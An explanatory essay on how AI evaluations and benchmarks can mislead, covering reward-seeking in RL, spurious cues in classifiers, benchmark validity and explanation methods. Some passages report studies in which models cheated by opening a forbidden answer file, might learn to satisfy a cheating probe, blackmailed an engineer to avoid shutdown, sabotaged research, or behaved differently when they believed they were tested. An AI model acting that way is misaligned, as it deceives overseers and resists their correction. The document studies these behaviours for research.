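Suppose a model practises 10,000 tasks. If the tasks are split evenly across 10 environments, the model gets 1,000 chances to learn a trick that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10. In both cases, it gets 10,000 chances to learn the strategy of working out what the grader rewards.

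But honest problem-solving and skills such as arithmetic also work across environments. Variety gives them the same advantage as reward-seeking over tricks specific to one environment, so it doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over doing the task. Training favours one over the other only where the two earn different rewards, as with the ten faulty tests out of 100. Fixing the graders therefore matters at least as much as adding environments, though even perfect graders would only make the two strategies earn equal rewards.

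These arguments come from simplified examples, and real training may behave differently. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This should let researchers test such arguments.

A trait can also spread when the grader doesn't reward it. Suppose half of a model's answers are careful and half careless, and only the careful ones are rewarded. If 80% of the careful answers and 40% of the careless ones include a table, tables appear in 60% of all answers. Training that leaves only the careful answers would raise this to 80%, even though the reward doesn't depend on tables. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's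 quality, but a trait positively correlated with quality became more common during training, and a negatively correlated one became rarer.

If the reward for an answer can't separate the two strategies, a developer can try rewarding how the model reached it. Booth describes such an attempt by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers that they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe, a tiny model that detects a pattern of activity inside a larger one, to penalise the activity associated with cheating. The company says this sharply reduced cheating, but it has only tested models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. A model might also learn to satisfy the probe, which is now part of the grader, while still cheating.

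### Training on cases like the test

Developers face the same difficulty when they train models to behave ethically. Anthropic had found that Claude and other models sometimes acted unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. The rates below are averages over three tests, which involved blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

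| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and reasons for it | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The last two methods look equally good on these tests. But in separate automated audits, training on similar dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in general, and the model trained on advice did best. The advice data was also far less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. The advice dataset was about 28 times smaller.

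Training on cases like those in the test therefore made the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues say the same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations.

The advice data worked mainly because of the quality of the replies. Claude had rewritten each one to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no further training. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which also looked nothing like the tests, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

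Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the training data. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so when it had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. A name should not affect whether sabotage is wrong, so part of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on an unintended cue.

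These results are encouraging for varied training, since good behaviour carried over to unfamiliar situations, but they don't settle whether the models had stopped seeking graders' approval. A reward-seeking model that predicts auditors will approve of good behaviour would also pass the audits. Unlike the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, these did not vary what the models believed about their graders.

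### Limits of the comparison with Hans

Hans could see the cue while he was tapping, so he only had to react to it. A language model usually gets its score after it has finished, so to tailor its answer to a grader it has to predict the grader's judgement. That requires some internal representation of the grader, whereas nothing in Pfungst's trials suggests that Hans had any idea what von Osten was looking for.

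Hans also couldn't do arithmetic without the cue, whereas a reward-seeking model may be able to do the task when no grader is present but might not do it. In this respect it is more like the CoinRun agent than Hans. Unlike Hans, who wanted carrots, the model might also seek approval as a means to some other end, such as avoiding further training that would change it.

Pfungst could block the horse's view and be fairly sure that the cue was gone. It is much harder to make sure that a model doesn't think it is being graded, and thinking so doesn't always make it behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that reason a great deal about tests and oversight, yet heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for.

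## What a benchmark score supports

When a developer reports that a model scored 90% on a benchmark, people tend to assume that it will be right about 90% of the time in use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what such scores can justify, recommends stating the intended inference exactly, listing the conditions that would make each step valid, and then gathering evidence that they hold. The usual inference has four premises:

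1. The model scored s on a sample from P.
2. The sample influenced neither the model's training nor the choice of model.
3. The items measure the ability that the benchmark claims to measure.
4. The place of use resembles P in every respect the model relies on.

If all four are true, the model should score about s in use.

### Marking and sampling

A benchmark score depends on how answers are marked as well as on the model. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave a medical language model 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without the X-rays. It declined to answer 251 of them and asked for the image. It got 55.3% of the remaining questions right, but its score was 49.8% when the researchers counted refusals as wrong. Either figure could be reported as "accuracy".

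*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that model rankings on cybersecurity benchmarks changed when the researchers used a standard scoring procedure. Some models' scores were too close to rank. On a benchmark called SecBench, Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.7%, Qwen3.6 89.1% and GPT-5.4 87.7%, each with a margin of error of more than two points either way.

Many benchmarks also aren't sampled from any particular P. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 7.0% of the benchmarks relied purely on random sampling from a defined set of possible items, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Using easily obtained data can bias a test. For example, AIME is a maths exam taken without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score doesn't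 predict accuracy with larger numbers.

A benchmark score describes how a model performed on the benchmark's items, which is enough to compare two models that answered the same ones. Predicting performance on new questions also requires assuming that they come from the same distribution, P, as the benchmark items. To support this assumption, a developer can publish the scoring code, describe how the items were chosen, and give a margin of error. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

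### Earlier use of the test

Contamination is the obvious threat to the second premise, but Bean and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark can become less reliable even if no questions leak into the training data, because researchers keep the techniques that raise scores on it. The whole field is then, in effect, using the benchmark as a validation set.

ImageNet provides the best evidence that model rankings can survive years of repeated testing on the same data. The models kept almost the same order on new pictures, but their scores fell, so the result is less reassuring about the scores themselves. A similar score on private questions written after the model was finished would be better evidence. Benchmark makers can also include a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to check whether the benchmark is in their training data.

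### What the items measure

Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for qualities that can't be measured directly, such as personality. "Reasoning" in a language model can't be measured directly either.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two of the standard checks using maths benchmarks. If several maths benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also distinguish mathematical reasoning from other abilities (discriminant validity). If a maths benchmark's scores tracked scores on a reading test as closely as those on other maths benchmarks, it might be measuring reading.

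Most benchmarks at least define their subject. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78.2% did, although nearly half of those definitions were contested. Evidence was scarcer:

| What the benchmark papers did | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

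The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covered papers from 2018 to 2024 and left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

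A benchmark can be valid even if nobody has written down why. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far when it cites a review of 445 benchmarks and concludes that the lack of evidence for construct validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and judged it generally valid for school maths, but they were less satisfied with it as a test of logical reasoning. The same score can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim but poor evidence for a broad one. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticisms, cites earlier researchers who considered it deceptive to present any benchmark as general-purpose.

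Tests of AI agents also raise the question of whether the grader checks the right thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues that a score of 82% on a widely used agent benchmark doesn't show that the agent has 82% of the intended capability. Several agent benchmarks grade by a fixed rule, which gives consistent marks even if it checks the wrong thing. To support the third premise, somebody has to compare the rule's marks with those of people who can judge whether the agent did the job.

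### Why resemblance depends on the model

No hospital or farm resembles P in every respect, so the fourth premise requires a resemblance only in what the model relies on. For example, a scanner that prints the date in a different corner doesn't affect a model that ignores the corners.

But this means the premise can be true of one model and false of another. In a barn with unfamiliar backgrounds, it holds for a classifier that relies on the animal's shape but not for one that relies on the background. If both score 90% on P, a farmer can't tell from the score which one to trust.

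The farmer could avoid the problem by labelling photographs from the barn and testing both classifiers on them. With 400 photographs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points. This is the best evidence available, but it covers only that barn, and only until conditions there change. Out-of-distribution accuracy also often rises predictably with test accuracy, but the farmer can use that pattern only if somebody has already measured it for the same shift, using other models.

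Without labeled data from the setting where a model will be used, a developer has to find out what the model relies on by changing the input and checking whether the answers change, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on the horse Clever Hans.

### Deleting the relevant part

If a classifier still does well without any of the information it should need, the rest of the input must contain a cue. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) applied this idea to five collections of recordings used in research on diagnosing illness from speech. Earlier work had found that classifiers could reach nearly 100% accuracy on a well-known Alzheimer's collection using only the silent parts of the recordings.

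They trained classifiers on the full recordings, on the first second alone, and on the stretches in which a speech detector found no speech. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a category's cases that a classifier finds with the share of its verdicts for that category that are right. They averaged this over the categories, weighted by size, so 1 is perfect. These are the results with features from wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech:

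| Collection and task | Full recording | No speech | First second |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, slurred speech (dysarthria) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DAIC-WOZ, depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS, place of recording | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

In three of the five collections, removing the speech made no difference to the score or even improved it. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the classifier's task there was to identify where each recording was made. Its score of 0.89 means that rooms or equipment leave detectable differences in the silence. If patients and healthy people are recorded in different rooms, a classifier can use those differences to diagnose them.

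The evidence is uneven, however. TORGO has only 15 speakers, which leaves about three for testing. In the depression data, 66 of 275 people were depressed, so a program that called everybody healthy would have an F1 score of about 0.66, not far below 0.74. The depression classifiers also scored identically on the full recording and its first second with all three sets of acoustic features, which is an odd coincidence and could be a processing error. For Parkinson's disease, the classifiers lost accuracy without speech, as they should. Jouaiti and Ma say they haven't identified the unintended cues or shown that these cues account for all of the performance. Loudness seemed a likely cue, but equalising it across the TORGO recordings left the silent parts just as informative.

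If a classifier trained only on the silent parts of recordings performs better than chance, the silence contains a cue, but a classifier trained on full recordings might not use it. To find out, a tester has to train on complete inputs and remove part of them only at test time. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of experiment in *Mask of truth*, using chest X-rays from the PadChest collection. Networks trained and tested on scans with a black box over the lungs had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view had an AUC of 0.60.

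Networks trained on complete scans also relied on what was outside the lungs. For all five conditions in the study, the networks did better with the lungs blacked out than with everything else blacked out. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, had already found that COVID-19 classifiers could do about as well on images without most of the lungs.

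Some conditions might be visible outside the lungs, so Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read the covered scans. The resident found 2 of 35 conditions, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This low detection rate makes it much less likely that the networks were using signs a doctor would recognise.

### What deletion can miss

A model that stays accurate after information is removed from its inputs isn't always at fault. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's disease from 1,980 brain scans. When they converted the scans to pure black and white, which removed the grey shades that distinguish brain tissues, accuracy was 81.6%, the same as before, so the networks evidently didn't need the shades. The brain shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, which makes its outline a legitimate clue. The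 researchers also suspect that the networks used an unintended clue, the edges left by software that removes the skull from the image. With the skull left in, accuracy on greyscale scans was only 71.1%.

Deletion can also miss a cue inside the relevant region. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc at the back of the eye. When Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks with the disc covered, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.58, so the rest of the image seemed to contain no useful cue. For networks trained on the disc alone, they then slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma pictures only, and the AUC rose from 0.78 to 1.0. The networks had apparently been using the size of the disc, which by itself is not a sign of glaucoma.

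*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes objects such as plasters and rulers, which have a definite place in the picture, from slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners, which affect the whole picture. Such shifts can't be covered, and covering an object may hide part of the disease underneath.

### Changing one property

Editing an image can test what a classifier relies on more specifically than deleting part of the image. Coloured calibration patches often appear next to harmless growths in ISIC, a large collection of skin photographs. *S²COPE* (2026) inserted a patch into pictures of malignant growths that a classifier had labelled correctly, and the classifier then got 74.9% of them wrong. Filtering out training pictures with patches and retraining the classifier only reduced this to 59.9%.

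A test that edits images needs a control, because any foreign object might cause a classifier to make errors. In the COVID-19 study described earlier, the researchers swapped random areas of the scans as well as the left-right markers. Without such a comparison, a tester can't tell how much of the 74.9% is due to the patch's association with harmless growths.

A tester can keep the question and change the image when testing systems that answer questions about images. Lotfinia and colleagues asked whether an X-ray showed a certain finding, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same in one version of the test and reversed in the other. A perfect system would keep all of its correct answers in the first version and change all of them in the second.

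| System | Answers changed, same finding | Answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral sometimes changed its answer when the image changed, but about equally often whether or not the finding had changed. The other four models used the image, but when a new image made their correct answers wrong, they still kept about half of those answers.

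This was hard to predict from the accuracy scores. The language model that was given no images outscored both Mistral and LLaVA-Med on the full set of questions. On the 452 questions whose correct answer was "yes", it scored 91.8% and outscored Gemma too. All of these systems have open weights, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Planting a known cue

A tester can also add a cue on purpose and measure how it affects the trained model. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) took a set of emotional speech recordings and added a cough at a random point to every recording labelled "happy" and to no others. The AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943 on held-out recordings with coughs added in the same way. A developer who knew only the scores would have preferred the model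 trained on the recordings with coughs.

Planted cues are most useful for checking methods that look for cues. On real data, nobody knows everything a model relies on, so a method that finds nothing may have missed something. Here the researchers knew where every cough was. Their method silenced random parts of a recording thousands of times, recorded how the model's output changed, and used those changes to estimate how much each tenth of a second mattered. The estimates distinguished the coughs from the rest of the recording with an AUC of 0.92.

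The result depends on how noticeable the cue is. A cough is loud and short, and a method that finds it could still miss a faint hum throughout the recording.

### Sites and subgroups chosen in advance

Testing at other sites can expose a cue that nobody thought to edit, if the cue works differently there. Sourget and colleagues tested their PadChest networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. For pneumonia, networks trained on complete scans had an AUC of 0.62, and those trained on scans without the lungs had at most 0.55. But networks trained on the lungs alone also did badly, at 0.55 to 0.59. A drop at a new site is a sign of a problem, but other tests are needed to identify it.

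The tester should choose the sites and subgroups before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can report only those where the model did well, or a critic only those where it did badly. Suppose a model performs equally well on 20 subgroups, and the test for each has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

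Lotfinia and colleagues guarded against this in two ways. They set their rule for classifying systems by how they used the images before swapping in X-rays with the opposite finding. They then applied the same rule to 1,380 questions from a second collection, CheXpert, and every system fell into the same category as before.

Their subgroup results show why the second collection was useful. When the finding changed, the image-only classifier corrected its answer more often for women than for men (63.0% versus 56.5%), but CheXpert showed no significant difference between the sexes. In both collections, the image-only classifier and Gemma showed a difference between X-rays taken from the back and those taken from the front.

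### What explanation maps miss

Heat maps seem to be a quicker way to find out what a model relies on. They showed that a model was relying on the copyright tag in the horse photographs, and SpRAy sorted thousands of heat maps into groups. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether such methods work for someone who doesn't already suspect the cue a model relies on.

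The researchers planted a visual cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one category of the training pictures. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue to other pictures switched its answer to that category more than 85% of the time. In pictures containing a tag, the heat maps highlighted it, but they were much less reliable for the blur. On pictures without the cue, which are all that an unsuspecting user might look at, the maps gave no clear sign that a model relied on a tag or stripes. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in models that ignored it.

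The researchers then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the participants were warned about possible cues and the others were not. For flawed models, the median ratings were:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
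| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Concept scores measure how much a model's answers depend on a concept the user names, such as "stripes". Only people who had both these scores and a warning rejected the flawed models. Without a warning, the explanations made people hesitate, but that wouldn't stop a hospital from buying the model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, defended explanations by measuring the information in them separately from people's ability to see it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. They then trained another program to tell flawed models from sound ones, using the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60. It was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. They also criticised the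 measures Adebayo and colleagues had used. On one of them, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 and ideal ones 1.000.

That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the experiment with 200 people. The second program could detect a flaw that people overlooked, but it had first learned from 70 models with the same flaw. A developer who could supply those models would already know the cue.

Newer methods try to find cues without such examples. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) traces links between the concepts inside an image model and looks for concepts that rarely accompany a category in unbiased pictures. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes suspicious concepts and suppresses them to see whether the model improves. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) searches the training data for words and other properties that predict the label, then tests which of them the model uses.

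Two of these methods use an explanation or a correlation only to suggest what a model might be relying on, then test that by intervening. This seems the right approach, because the tools have limitations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that programs trained to detect a concept inside a model often rely on spurious correlations themselves. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), finding spurious correlations is still a significant challenge for current methods.

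### The case for benchmarks

This testing takes time, and a developer with 50 candidate models can't audit each one. Benchmarks take less time and test every model on the same questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that a model's scores on five benchmarks predicted its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. In a related experiment, predicted scores ranked two models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores differed by at least five points.

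Benchmark rankings of models also often hold on new data. *Position* (2025), a paper that objects to giving AI systems human exams, accepts this defence of benchmarks by the researcher Moritz Hardt, but adds that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. That condition seriously limits the defence for commercial language models, whose training data differ and are mostly secret.

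Rankings can depend on the mix of questions too. Suppose model A gets 90% of algebra questions and 60% of geometry questions right, while model B gets 70% and 85%. On a test with equal numbers of each, B leads 77.5% to 75%. If four fifths of the questions are algebra, A leads 84% to 73%. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found that changing the mix of questions shifted a model's score by 3.4 points on average in English and 5.0 in Korean, and sometimes changed which model came first.

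The success in predicting other scores from five benchmarks is also ambiguous. It suggests that benchmarks have a lot in common, which supports convergent validity. But if a few scores predict nearly all the others, tests with different names may measure the same abilities, and could even reward the same shortcut.

Benchmarks are therefore well suited to narrowing 50 models down to three. Three is few enough for a developer to test each model by deleting and editing parts of its inputs, and by trying it where it will be used.

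### Reporting a score

Bean and colleagues' checklist for benchmark makers includes defining the ability being tested, checking for contamination, reporting uncertainty and analysing errors. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to publish the result for every question, not just the total. Readers could then work out the accuracy on a subgroup or recalculate the score for their own mix of questions. Jouaiti and Ma recommend that speech studies routinely report how well a classifier does on silence or very short excerpts.

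A careful report on the cow and camel classifier that relies on the background might say the following. The classifier labelled 95% of 10,000 photographs correctly, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The developers drew the photographs at random from the collection that supplied the training data, and used them only for this final measurement. The classifier mislabelled every cow on sand and every camel on grass. Erasing the animals left overall accuracy at 95%, while shuffling the backgrounds lowered it to 50%. The developers expect about 95% accuracy only where backgrounds match the animals as often as in training, and they have not tested the classifier on any other farm.
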